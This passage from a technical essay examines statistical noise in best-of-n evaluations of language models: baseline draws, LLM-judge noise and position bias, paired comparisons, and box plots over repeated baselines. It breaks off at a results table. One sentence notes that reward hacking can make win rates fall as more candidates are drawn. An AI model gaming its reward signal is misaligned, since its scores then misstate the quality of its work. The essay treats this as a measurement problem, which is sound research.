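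A best-of-n comparison is also paired, since both answers respond to the same prompt. Here, prediction noise combines the candidate pool, which determines one answer, with the baseline draw, which determines the other. The formulas for wins and losses carry over directly. The percentages may not, because they come from tests in which a model wins a question only when it is right and the other is wrong, and all other questions are ties, whereas a judge comparing letters can prefer one of two acceptable answers.

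Results differ for scores given to single answers, which can vary much more between questions than between answers to the same question. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times each, then had the same five models grade every answer from 1 to 10. For the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance in scores was 1.53 between questions and only 0.27 between answers to the same question. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated variance between answers to the same question was zero.

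The large question variance matters less for best-of-n, because a hard prompt is hard for both answers. The zeros are more relevant. If judges cannot reliably tell a strong model's ordinary answers apart, redrawing the baseline changes little of substance, and a judge forced to pick a winner may pick largely at random. Most of the apparent variance from the baseline draw could then be judge noise.

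### Prompt sampling in one study, answer noise in another

Ayyagari's main conclusion seems to contradict the finding that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. He ranked the ten models by win rate and used the bootstrap to simulate repeated evaluations. The ranking has nine neighbouring pairs, and he counted a pair as unresolved if the higher-placed model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the simulations. The results below are with Gemini as the judge.

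| What varied in the simulation | Unresolved pairs, Arena-Hard | Unresolved pairs, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Judge runs only | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Both | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Adding judge noise to prompt sampling left no additional pairs unresolved. Ayyagari ran the same analysis for seven combinations of judge and benchmark, and judge noise added an unresolved pair in only one of them. He concluded that most of the uncertainty in the rankings came from the finite sample of prompts.

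The two studies divide the noise differently. Ayyagari had only one stored answer from each model to each prompt, so whenever the bootstrap draws a prompt, it draws the same answers. The share of noise attributed to prompts therefore includes random variation in answer quality. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* has many answers to each question, so it can measure that variation separately.

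Both results can hold, as an invented example shows. Suppose 30% of the variance comes from differences between prompts, 60% from randomness in the answers and 10% from the judge. A study that regenerates answers and grades them against an answer key would find twice as much noise from answers as from questions. A study that stores one answer per prompt and reruns the judge would attribute 10% of the variance to the judge and 90% to the prompts, because it would count the 60% from the answers as differences between prompts.

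Temperature adds to the contrast because Ayyagari's models generated their answers at temperature 0, where a second answer to the same prompt would usually be much like the first. So more of the variance is between prompts, as it was on CRUXEval at a low temperature.

Separating answer noise from judge noise requires repeating both the answering and the judging. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) collected three sets of answers from each of three AI systems to 120 questions about office documents, and had a panel of three judge models grade each set three times. The standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points between sets of answers, depending on the system, and 0.15 to 0.18 between gradings of the same set. They concluded that new answers were a better use of the budget than new gradings. Three repetitions give only rough estimates. Also, a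 panel that votes on whether an answer contains a specific fact is probably more consistent than a single judge choosing the better of two letters.

None of these studies redrew the baseline answers in a best-of-n comparison. Together, they make it likely that the baseline draw adds more noise than the judge does when the judge runs at temperature 0 and the model samples its answers at an ordinary temperature. They don't show how large either source of noise is, which depends on the judge and on how similar the two answers are. Rerunning the judge on one stored set of baselines doesn't measure noise from the baseline draw.

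### Position and wording

The judge can introduce bias that does not show up as noise. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first, and the selected answer always comes first, the delta is too high by about the same amount in every repetition, so redrawing baselines, pools or verdicts will not reveal the bias.

The shift can be large. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four LLM judges pairs of news summaries of similar length in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts. When the article was above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of the pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. A system whose summaries always came first would therefore have a delta 51 points above its average over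 both orders. When the article was below the summaries, the preference reversed, and the same system's delta would be 18 points below its average. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article.

A judge can be very repeatable and still have a strong position bias. Haiku hardly ever changed its verdict in Ayyagari's re-runs, which kept the answers in the same order. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order on a different task, summary evaluation, and recorded 908 comparisons in which Haiku's verdicts were inconsistent. Haiku chose whichever answer came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one.

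Judging each pair in both orders makes it possible to calculate the position bias. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) treats a verdict as the sum of a preference for an answer, q, and a preference for a position, b, with verdicts for the first position counted as positive. The verdict is q + b when the selected answer comes first and −q + b when it comes second, so half the difference between the two verdicts is q and half their sum is b. If the judge picks the first answer both times, q is 0 and b is 1, and the comparison gives no evidence about which answer is better. Choosing the order at random for each prompt also removes the bias on average, but it adds noise, because the verdict on a pair where the judge always picks the first answer then depends on which order was chosen.

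Yagubyan's results suggest that position bias differs even between judges from the same company. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the answer labelled as first won the majority of trials on 21 of the 29 tasks (72%), more than chance would readily explain. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17 (59%), which could easily be chance. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers labelled as first and GPT-4o wrote the others, so the 72% may partly reflect GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own writing.

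The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and tried both versions on ten tasks, with 20 trials per version. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be judge noise, since 20 trials can easily give different majorities when a judge is close to evenly split. Zarei and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed only in whether they allowed a tie. When the judge named a winner under both sets, 10% to 24% of the verdicts still changed. Such changes need not average out over a large test set, so two deltas are comparable only if the judge received the same instructions for both.

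## Comparing selection methods against a shared baseline

Best-of-n studies usually report more than one delta. Gupta and Srikumar tested four verifiers on six models, with pools of 5 to 100 candidates and a single baseline sample. A study like this can support four kinds of conclusion, and the baseline draw can undermine some much more than others.

| Conclusion | Example | Effect of redrawing the baseline |
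|---|---|---|
| Sign | Best-of-n improves the answers | Can reverse it if the expected delta is small |
| Level | The improvement is 20 points | Shifts it by the full baseline-draw noise |
| Difference | Verifier A beats verifier B | Largely cancels if A and B face the same baseline answers |
| Shape | Gains grow with n and then level off | Largely cancels for the same reason |

On a test set of 250 prompts with no ties and the same win chance on every prompt, an expected delta of +20 has a baseline-draw standard deviation of 6.2 points. Fewer than one draw in a thousand would make the delta negative, but about one in three would move it by more than 6 points. If the expected delta were only +5, about one draw in five would make best-of-n look harmful.

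Comparing two verifiers or measuring the shape of a curve requires subtracting one delta from another. The noise in the result depends on whether both deltas used the same baseline answers.

### Two verifiers, one baseline answer

Suppose verifiers A and B each select a letter to the landlord, and the judge ranks all letters consistently. A's letter beats 70% of the model's ordinary letters, so its position is 0.7. B's letter is at 0.6. The baseline letter is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

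Both selected letters beat a baseline below 0.6 and lose to one above 0.7. The verdicts differ only when the baseline is between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens 10% of the time. A's wins minus B's wins is therefore 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

With a separate baseline for each verifier, the two verdicts are independent and their variances add up to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.45, five times as much. For letters at positions a and b, with a above b, the two variances are

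$$\text{shared: } (a-b)\,[1-(a-b)] \qquad \text{separate: } a(1-a)+b(1-b).$$

Using separate baselines increases the variance by 2b(1 − a), which is twice the covariance of the two verdicts. This increase is never negative, so sharing the baseline never adds noise if the judge is consistent.

For deltas, these variances are four times as large. Over 250 such prompts, A's expected delta is +40 and B's is +20. The 20-point difference has a standard deviation of 3.8 points with shared baselines and 8.5 points with separate ones. Matching the precision of 250 prompts with shared baselines would take 1,250 prompts with separate ones.

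The saving is usually smaller in practice, because A's letter will be better on some prompts and B's on others. If the two verifiers picked letters of unrelated quality, the variance of the difference in wins would average 1/6 with a shared baseline and 1/3 with separate ones, so sharing would only halve it. But two verifiers that choose from the same pool sometimes select the same letter, and sharing then removes all the baseline noise on that prompt.

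Judge noise does not cancel, because the judge still gives two verdicts. Ayyagari found a 5% disagreement rate for Gemini, and noise at that rate could raise the standard deviation from 3.8 points to as much as 4.7.

A reader who compares deltas from two papers is using two separate baselines. Medical researchers face the same problem when one set of trials compares drug B with a placebo and another compares drug C with a placebo. *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* (2012) explains that the variance of the indirect comparison between B and C is the sum of the variances of the two placebo comparisons. If the trials are split evenly, each set also has only half of them, which doubles its variance. An indirect comparison therefore needs about four times as many trials as a direct one, a result that *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons* (2011) cites for trials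 of similar precision.

### Sharing a baseline and sharing a random seed

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same covariance argument to shared random numbers. Two models draw their words with the same random numbers, so neither has better luck than the other. On tests with an answer key, this reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% when the models were similar. It made almost no difference when the models were very different, because their scores were then nearly uncorrelated.

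In pairwise comparisons, sharing random numbers between the two opponents can change the expected win rate itself. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared a compressed version of Llama 8B with three close relatives, sharing random numbers increased the number of ties by 11–24%. The ranking also changed, with the original model holding first place alone instead of sharing it with its 8-bit version.

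Two verifiers can share a baseline because each one's selected answer is still compared with an ordinary random answer, so its expected delta stays the same. But the baseline must not reuse the random seed of any candidate. A baseline letter generated with the first candidate's seed, for example, would be a copy of that candidate. With five candidates and a judge that agrees with the verifier, the selected letter would then win 80% of the time, tie 20% of the time and never lose, giving a delta of +80 instead of the correct +66.7.

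### How much pairing helps in real tests

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows how much precision experimenters can gain from a paired analysis, which subtracts two models' scores question by question. An unpaired analysis treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of problems. The paper's example uses models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With averaging, each model answers every problem several times.

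| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging alone leaves the noise from the difficulty of the problems, and pairing alone leaves the noise from the answers.

The second example is the pair of training runs tested on SWE-bench Verified. Run B scored higher than run A throughout training, but the unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. The paired analysis put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

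The exact gains may not carry over to best-of-n, but the reasoning does, because testing two verifiers on the same prompts and giving them the same baseline answers are both forms of pairing.

An experimenter can lose this advantage by reporting the results badly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* criticises leaderboards that give each model a single error bar. CRUXEval, for example, calculates its error bars against a fixed reference model. Two models can both differ greatly from the reference but hardly differ from each other. Their error bars then measure the noise in each model's comparison with the reference, and are a poor guide to how the two models compare.

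Over 250 prompts, the 95% interval for verifier A's delta runs from about 29 to 51, and verifier B's runs from about 8 to 32. With a shared baseline, the difference of 20 points is more than five standard errors from zero, even though the intervals overlap. A paper that compares verifiers should therefore report the standard error of the difference as well as the error bar of each delta.

### A curve from 5 to 100 candidates

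Each point on a curve over n also represents a selection method, and all of them are compared against the same baseline. In the following invented example, the expected delta rises from +20 at n = 5 to +35 at n = 100, and every prompt has the same win chance at a given n. Suppose the baseline letters happen to be rather weak, so the delta at n = 5 comes out 6 points too high. With 250 prompts, an error at least this large in either direction occurs in about a third of draws. The last column shows the average effect of the same baseline letters on the rest of the curve.

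| n | Expected delta | Average delta with the weak baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +20 | +26 |
| 10 | +26 | +32 |
| 25 | +33 | +38 |
| 50 | +34 | +39 |
| 100 | +35 | +40 |

The curve keeps almost the same shape but sits 5 or 6 points too high. If a larger pool always gives a letter at least as good as a smaller pool does, any baseline that loses to the letter from five candidates also loses to the letter from a hundred. The curve then can't fall, whichever baselines are used, so a smooth rise is no evidence that its height is right.

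The gain in win rate as n increases is estimated much more precisely than the win rate itself. In this example, the 15-point gain from n = 5 to n = 100 has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. With fresh baselines at every n, the standard deviation would be 8.6 points, and the 2-point gain from n = 25 to n = 100 would be undetectable.

Real verifiers do not improve their choice on every prompt. At the opposite extreme, a verifier that ranks letters at random just swaps one ordinary letter for another. If the pool of 100 includes the pool of 50, this verifier selects the same letter on half of the prompts and an unrelated one on the other half. The change in win rate from 50 to 100 then has a standard deviation of 3.7 points over 250 prompts, even with a shared baseline. A rise or fall of one or two points on the flat part of a curve may therefore be chance.

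Reward hacking can cause a real decline in the win-rate curve as n grows. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-n that penalises candidates the model was unlikely to write, and they prove that its performance does not decay as n grows. To test this, an experimenter should compare the variant and standard best-of-n against the same baseline answers and look at the gap between their curves.

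### When several verifiers agree

If four verifiers are compared against the same baseline answers in Hindi, all four may have low deltas because the model happened to write unusually good baseline answers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that selection works poorly in Hindi than it would be if each verifier had its own baseline sample.

*Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* (Kudenchuk and Hallstrom, 2008) describes a possible case of this in medicine. A large heart failure trial compared an implanted defibrillator and the drug amiodarone with the same placebo group. Overall, the defibrillator reduced deaths by 23% and the drug had no significant effect. Among patients with more advanced disease, however, the defibrillator seemed useless and the drug harmful, although other trials had found that defibrillators helped such patients most.

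When two treatments share a control group and all three groups are the same size, the expected correlation between the treatments' results is about 0.5. For this trial, Kudenchuk and Hallstrom calculated 0.55 across seven subgroups of patients. The observed correlation was 0.92, which would occur by chance about 5% of the time. When they compared the drug with the defibrillator without using the placebo group, they found no significant difference between patients with milder and more advanced disease. They concluded that chance variation in the placebo group was the more likely explanation, though they had only the published results and could not rule out others.

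False positives also tend to occur together when comparisons share a baseline. According to *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* (2021), a shared control lowers the chance of at least one false positive, compared with separate controls, but if one occurs, more are likely. Similarly, weak baseline letters could make several useless verifiers look helpful at once.

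### Different models have different baselines

Baseline errors do not cancel in comparisons between models, because each model writes its own baseline answers. If two models have deltas of +35 and +20 on 250 prompts, the 15-point difference has a standard deviation of up to 8.6 points.

The two deltas also lack a common reference point, because each measures how much a model improves on its own ordinary answers. A model whose letters range from terrible to decent has a lot to gain from selection, so it might gain 35 points and still write worse letters than a model that gains 20. Ranking the models requires comparing them directly or against a common opponent, such as an anchor model.

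One advantage of separate baselines is that a single lucky draw cannot explain good results across several models. Gupta and Srikumar's best verifier produced large deltas for all six models, each with its own baseline answers. Good results for one model at six values of n would be much weaker evidence that best-of-n helps, because all six comparisons would share one baseline.

### Leaving the baseline out

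An experimenter who only wants to know whether verifier A beats verifier B can show the judge the two selected letters and ask which is better. This takes one verdict per prompt instead of two and avoids the noise from a baseline draw.

Comparing A and B directly gives a result on a different scale from comparing each with the baseline. If A's letter is at 0.7 and B's is at 0.6 on every prompt, A wins every direct comparison and the delta is +100, although the two deltas against the baseline differ by only 20 points. This is because the direct comparison counts how often A's letter is better, while the baseline comparison also reflects how much better it is.

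The two methods can even favour different verifiers. Suppose A's letter is slightly better than B's on 60% of prompts (0.65 against 0.60) and much worse on the other 40% (0.50 against 0.80), where each number is the chance of beating an ordinary letter. A wins the direct comparison by 60% to 40%, but against ordinary letters A wins 59% of the time and B wins 68%. Both results are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether a few large improvements are worth more than many small ones.

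An inconsistent judge can also produce conflicting results. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or is inconsistent in a similar way. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4% of prompts when the three answers came from models of clearly different strength, and on 8.5% when the models were similar in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts in every case. In best-of-n, all the answers come from one model, so 8.5% is probably the better guide for a judge of GPT-4-Turbo's quality.

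Comparing two selection methods directly usually takes fewer prompts than comparing each with a shared baseline. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, call a prompt informative about two systems if their verdicts against a shared opponent differ. They calculate that if informative prompts favour one system by 55% to 45%, a one-sided test needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a direct comparison without ties, every prompt is informative. With a random baseline and two selected letters of unrelated quality, only a third are, so detecting the same split would take about 1,850 prompts.

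For up to three systems, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair directly, which takes no more verdicts than comparing each system with an outside opponent. Four verifiers form six pairs, and the number grows quickly as more are added. Testing more pairs also makes a false positive more likely. With six independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired analysis to any number of systems. In a test of six models on 1,497 shared questions, claims about which model ranked higher held up only when the analysis paired the questions and corrected for the number of comparisons.

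## Box plots over several baselines

The formulas bound how far a new set of baseline answers can move a delta, but an experimenter can also measure the movement by drawing the baselines several times, recalculating the delta each time and looking at the spread, usually in a box plot. Gupta and Srikumar used such a plot to argue that their findings do not depend on which baseline answers they drew.

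### Making the plot

1. Fix the prompts and run best-of-n once, so that every prompt has a selected answer.
2. Have the model write one ordinary answer to every prompt. Together these answers form one baseline draw.
3. Have the judge compare each selected answer with the new baseline answer, and calculate the delta over the whole test set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, keeping the same selected answers, until there are K deltas.
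5. Draw a box from the lower quartile of the K deltas to the upper quartile, with a line across it at the median and whiskers reaching out towards the smallest and largest deltas.

In an invented example, five draws give deltas of 14.1, 15.0, 15.4, 16.0 and 16.3 points. The median is 15.4, and the box runs from 15.0 to 16.0 under a common rule for quartiles.

*Visualizing samples with box plots* (Krzywinski and Altman, 2014) describes two conventions for the whiskers. In Tukey's style, each whisker ends at the most extreme point within 1.5 box heights of the box, and anything further out appears as a separate dot. In Spear's style, the whiskers run to the minimum and the maximum. The box here is 1 point high, so Tukey's whiskers could reach as far as 13.5 and 17.5. All five deltas lie inside those limits, so the whiskers end at 14.1 and 16.3 under both conventions.

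Best-of-n helps with all five draws, but the size of the improvement varies a little. A paper that happened to use the first draw would report 14.1 points, and one that used the last would report 16.3.

The five deltas span 2.2 points from lowest to highest, the box is 1.0 point high, and the standard deviation is 0.87 points. "The results vary by about a point" and "the results vary by about two points" could therefore both be fair descriptions of this plot, so anyone reporting the spread has to say which measure they mean.

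### Five points are too few for quartiles

A box plot summarizes a set of numbers with five values: the median, two quartiles and two whisker ends. Five deltas are already that few, and the Node, a community site for biologists, points out that a box plot of five points adds no information beyond the points themselves. Krzywinski and Altman treat five points as the minimum and prefer more, and *Bring on the box plots*, advice from the journal *Nature Methods*, sets the same minimum.

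Even at the minimum, the box depends on the software, because statisticians have not agreed on one way to calculate quartiles. Some programs take the second and fourth of five sorted values, so the box runs from 15.0 to 16.0. Others leave out the median and take the middle of each remaining half, so the box runs from 14.55 to 16.15 and is 1.6 points high instead of 1.0.

The choice of whisker rule can also affect whether a point counts as an outlier. If the lowest delta were 13.0 instead of 14.1, the first rule, with its limit of 13.5, would show it as an isolated dot. The second rule, with its limit of 10.8, would extend the whisker to 13.0. A reader might dismiss the dot as a freak result but accept the same value as normal variation when it is the end of a whisker.

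When K is 5, the first rule makes the box too short on average and the second makes it too tall. If the deltas follow a bell curve, the true distance between the quartiles is 1.35 standard deviations. The first rule gives 0.99 on average, about a quarter too small, and the second gives 1.66, almost a quarter too large.

Using the standard deviation avoids the disagreement over how to compute quartiles, but five draws are too few to estimate it precisely either. A standard deviation of 0.87 points from five draws has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.5 points.

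A different problem with the range is that it grows as the experimenter collects more draws, because a sixth delta can extend it but never shrink it. Engineers who monitor factory processes have long used tables of the expected range. SAS's *D2 Function* defines the constant in those tables, d₂, as the average range of K independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The values of d₂ below, and the typical variation of the range around it, come from the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*. The last column applies them to baseline draws with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

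| Number of draws, K | Expected range, in standard deviations | Its own standard deviation | Range if one standard deviation is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 1.7 ± 1.3 points |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.89 | 2.5 ± 1.3 points |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.86 | 3.5 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.80 | 4.6 ± 1.2 points |
| 20 | 3.74 | 0.73 | 5.6 ± 1.1 points |

A range of 3.5 points over five draws and a range of 4.6 over ten may reflect the same noise. Dividing each range by d₂ makes them comparable, but this requires knowing K, the number of draws. In the invented example, 2.2 / 2.33 gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.95 points, close to the 0.87 from the usual formula.

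With few draws, the simplest improvement is to plot every delta as a dot and print K next to the dots. Krzywinski and Altman recommend showing individual points for fewer than five values and always stating the sample size. They found that fewer than 20% of the box-plot figures in *Nature Methods* in 2013 gave both the sample size and the whisker type in the legend.

A bigger improvement comes from using data the experimenter already has. Each delta is an average over hundreds of verdicts, so looking only at the K averages discards most of the information about noise in those verdicts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends calculating the variance separately for each prompt and averaging the results. If the selected letter to the landlord gets verdicts of +1, +1, −1, +1 and +1 against five baseline letters, the estimated variance for that prompt is 0.8 (the squared distances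 from the mean add up to 3.2, divided by K − 1 = 4). The average of these variances over all the prompts, divided by the number of prompts, estimates the variance of the delta.

In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate of the noise variance from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. The estimate from totals is typically off by around 70%, compared with around 3% for the estimate from individual questions.

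The gain is so large because the baseline answers are independent of each other, so the five deltas reflect only one arbitrary way of grouping them. The experimenter could instead pick one of the five stored verdicts at random for each prompt, calculate a delta, and repeat this a thousand times. A box plot of those thousand deltas would have stable quartiles. Its spread would be slightly too small, because five stored verdicts vary less than the model's full set of possible answers. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.12 (the square root of 5/4) corrects for this.

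### What stays the same in every draw

All K deltas use the same prompts and the same selected answers. If the candidate pools happened to contain unusually good letters, or the test set happened to contain prompts on which selection works well, every delta is too high, and the box can be narrow but in the wrong place. The spread includes some judge noise, but it doesn't show a bias that affects every draw equally.

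A box plot over baselines is therefore narrower than a proper error bar. In the earlier example, the delta was 15 points on 2,100 prompts, and half of the variance came from the baseline draw. Using the plot as an error bar would give a margin of 3 points either way, when the correct margin is more than 4.

*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, warns against this kind of mistake. The researchers ran one model three times with different random seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks they measured, as they had expected to find little variation with greedy decoding. They state that these figures show only that a rerun gives nearly the same score. They say nobody should use the figures to decide whether two models differ, because every run used the same test items and the choice of items was the dominant source of uncertainty.

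A summary statistic can also overstate stability when the things compared are very different from each other. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, shows box plots over 20 seeds and reports an intraclass correlation of 0.949, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the models and test conditions instead of from the seeds. The paper concludes that its scores reflect stable properties of the models.

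A correlation of 0.95 can leave individual results uncertain. If scores differ between models and conditions with a standard deviation of 20 points, that correlation is compatible with seed noise of 4.6 points. This noise is small compared with the gap between a strong model and a weak one, but large compared with the gap between two similar models. A figure with one box per model has the same problem. Its vertical axis has to cover all the models, so a box that is 2 points high looks tiny whether the model's delta is 20 or 1.

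### One random sample against another

A null comparison shows what the same procedure produces when there is no underlying difference to detect. The experimenter has the judge compare two ordinary, unselected answers to each prompt. Plotting several of these null deltas beside the real ones lets the reader judge the size of the real deltas without relying on a formula.

Each answer in a null pair is equally likely to win, so the expected score is 0 on every prompt. There are no differences between prompts in the expected score, and all the variance comes from the draws and the judge. If a share t of the verdicts are ties and the test set has m prompts, the standard deviation of a null delta is

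$$\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{m}},$$

which without ties is 2.2 points for 2,100 prompts and 6.3 for 250. Five null deltas on 2,100 prompts might be −2.6, −1.1, 0.4, 1.5 and 2.3. Deltas between 14.1 and 16.3 are clearly separate from these, while a delta of 2 would sit among them.

Each null delta needs fresh answers on both sides. If an experimenter reuses one set of ordinary answers against different opponents, that set may happen to be unusually good, which would raise all the null deltas together. With 2,100 prompts and a consistent judge that never declares a tie, the centre of a plot made this way would typically be 1.3 points from zero, and the individual deltas would scatter around that centre with a standard deviation of 1.8. An experimenter who has stored six baseline answers per prompt can pair them to get three null deltas that share no answers, which requires extra verdicts but no new answers.

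The null comparison also checks the judge for position bias. If the first sample always appears in first position, a judge that favours that position will produce a null delta far from zero. Redrawing the baselines cannot reveal this bias.

Showing the judge two identical copies of one answer takes less compute than comparing two random samples, but it does not replace that comparison. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call a judge's preference between two exact duplicates "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor gives in darkness. Two Qwen models, each with two sets of instructions, showed no such preference on any of 102 items. Of the further judges the team tried on the same items, one preferred a copy twice.

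In an earlier experiment, Usami and colleagues built 60 pairs of equally good answers, which met the same checklist of requirements in different words, and showed each pair in both orders. Three judges had all declared ties on 40 pairs of identical texts, but on these pairs Llama-3.1-8B named a winner every time and chose the same position in both orders for 58 of the 60. Qwen2.5-14B named a winner 99% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 26% of the time. Two random letters to the landlord are also different texts of similar quality, so a judge can pass the duplicate test and still decide such pairs by position.

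### Box plots over seeds

Box plots over repeated runs are more common in tests with an answer key. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each on three sets of mathematics problems. For AIME'24, a competition with 30 problems, they drew box plots of the results for one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and marked the scores that recent methods had reached by training that model further. The improvements all fell within the range of the original model's scores across seeds.

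A box plot over seeds shows variation in the answers under test, because the model answers the problems again with each new seed. In a best-of-n plot over baselines, the answers under test stay fixed and the baseline answers they are compared with change. Both plots hold the questions fixed, and both have taller boxes when the test set is small. With 30 problems, sampling answers can produce a standard deviation of up to 9.1 points in accuracy. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 1.1 points for a win rate, or 2.2 for a delta.

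This difference in scale explains why the two kinds of plot can support opposite conclusions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that published gains on AIME'24 could be luck and advised using at least ten seeds for test sets of that size. When a best-of-n study averages over thousands of prompts, noise from the same source can have little effect on its results.

Their study also shows how easily spread can be misdescribed. They write that the standard deviation across seeds was between 5 and 15 points. A standard deviation of 15 points is mathematically impossible if the answers to the 30 problems are independent, and their results table gives 3.3 to 7.7 points on AIME'24 for this model and its retrained versions. The 15 points are more likely to be a range. With 20 seeds, the expected range is 3.7 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 4 points would give a range of about 15 points.

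Two models can differ in average accuracy even when their boxes overlap. A box shows how much single runs vary, and adding runs reduces the uncertainty of the average but doesn't shrink the box. Over ten seeds, the original model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and a retrained version called DeepScaleR averaged 37.0% with a standard deviation of 6.6. Many of their single-run scores would fall in the same range. But the averages differ by 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, which is hard to attribute to the choice of seeds, and DeepScaleR gained a similar 8 points on the 30 different problems of AIME'25. Open-RS1, another retrained version, averaged 28.9% on AIME'24, almost the same as the original.

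In a box plot over several baselines, the right comparison for a single published delta is the spread of single deltas. The average of K deltas has a smaller error than a single delta, at least for the error that comes from the baseline draw.

### The pilot study by Gupta and Srikumar

Gupta and Srikumar's May 2025 study tested whether best-of-n improves text in languages other than English. They used six open-weight models: Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-2.5 at 14B and 72B, and Aya Expanse at 8B and 32B (sizes in billions of parameters). One set of prompts consisted of open-ended requests in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Portuguese, Punjabi, Russian, Telugu and Turkish. The other covered seven languages from m-ArenaHard, a collection of translated prompts weighted towards programming and mathematics.

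Two of the four verifiers were perplexity scores, from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2B. The other two, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B and GRM-Gemma-2B, were reward models built on the same two networks and trained only on English preferences. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge. The baseline was one answer per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least probable words.

Gupta and Srikumar knew that this baseline was random. They thought using several baselines throughout would take too many resources to be practical, so they ran a pilot with one verifier, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, and drew a box plot with one box for each of the six models. In the main text they describe the variation as less than 2 percentage points and conclude that their findings are robust to the choice of baseline, but in the appendix they describe it as "around 2 % points".

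They don't say how many baselines went into each box, or whether the 2 points are a range, the height of a box or a standard deviation. We can check which readings are plausible using the theoretical ceiling and the number of prompts. The open-ended prompts came from the *Aya Evaluation Suite*, whose dataset card lists 250 human-written prompts each for Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese, Telugu and Turkish, and 200 translated and hand-corrected prompts each for Hindi and Russian. Gupta and Srikumar translated the Hindi set into Punjabi, which adds another 200.

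Arabic appears in both parts of the suite, but the published deltas show that its results come from the part with 250 Arabic prompts. Two thirds of the Arabic deltas are exact multiples of 0.4 points, the smallest possible step with 250 prompts, and the rest fit if one or two verdicts were missing. The total is then 2,100 prompts, and the standard deviation of the nine-language average is at most 2.2 points.

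| Meaning of "2 points" | Implied standard deviation | Share of the maximum variance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.0 points | 83% |
| Height of the box | 1.5 points | 46% |
| 2 points either side of the centre, five baselines | 1.7 points | 61% |
| Full range, five baselines | 0.9 points | 15% |
| Full range, ten baselines | 0.6 points | 9% |

The pilot result is possible under every reading, because none exceeds the ceiling. A standard deviation of 2 points would require few ties and a similar chance of winning on almost every prompt. The box height and the "either side" reading agree best with the rough estimates of 50% to 70% for the baseline draw's share.

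A full range of 2 points over five or more baselines would be surprisingly small. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, a single model would have a range that narrow about 12% of the time, and all six models would in far fewer than one in 10,000 pilots. Frequent ties could explain the small range, as could a pilot with only two or three baselines. Ties did occur in one Arabic comparison over 250 prompts, where wins exceeded losses by 33. Without ties, that difference would be an even number. The paper does not give the tie rate.

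The ceiling is better evidence of stability than the pilot because it also applies to the three verifiers the pilot left out. The spread is small mainly because of averaging over so many prompts, and would have been small even if the baseline had mattered a great deal on each prompt.

### Which of the findings are robust

Gupta and Srikumar published their results for every language at n = 100. The following deltas are for the open-ended prompts, averaged across the nine languages.

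| Model | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Reward model, Gemma | Reward model, Llama (URM) |
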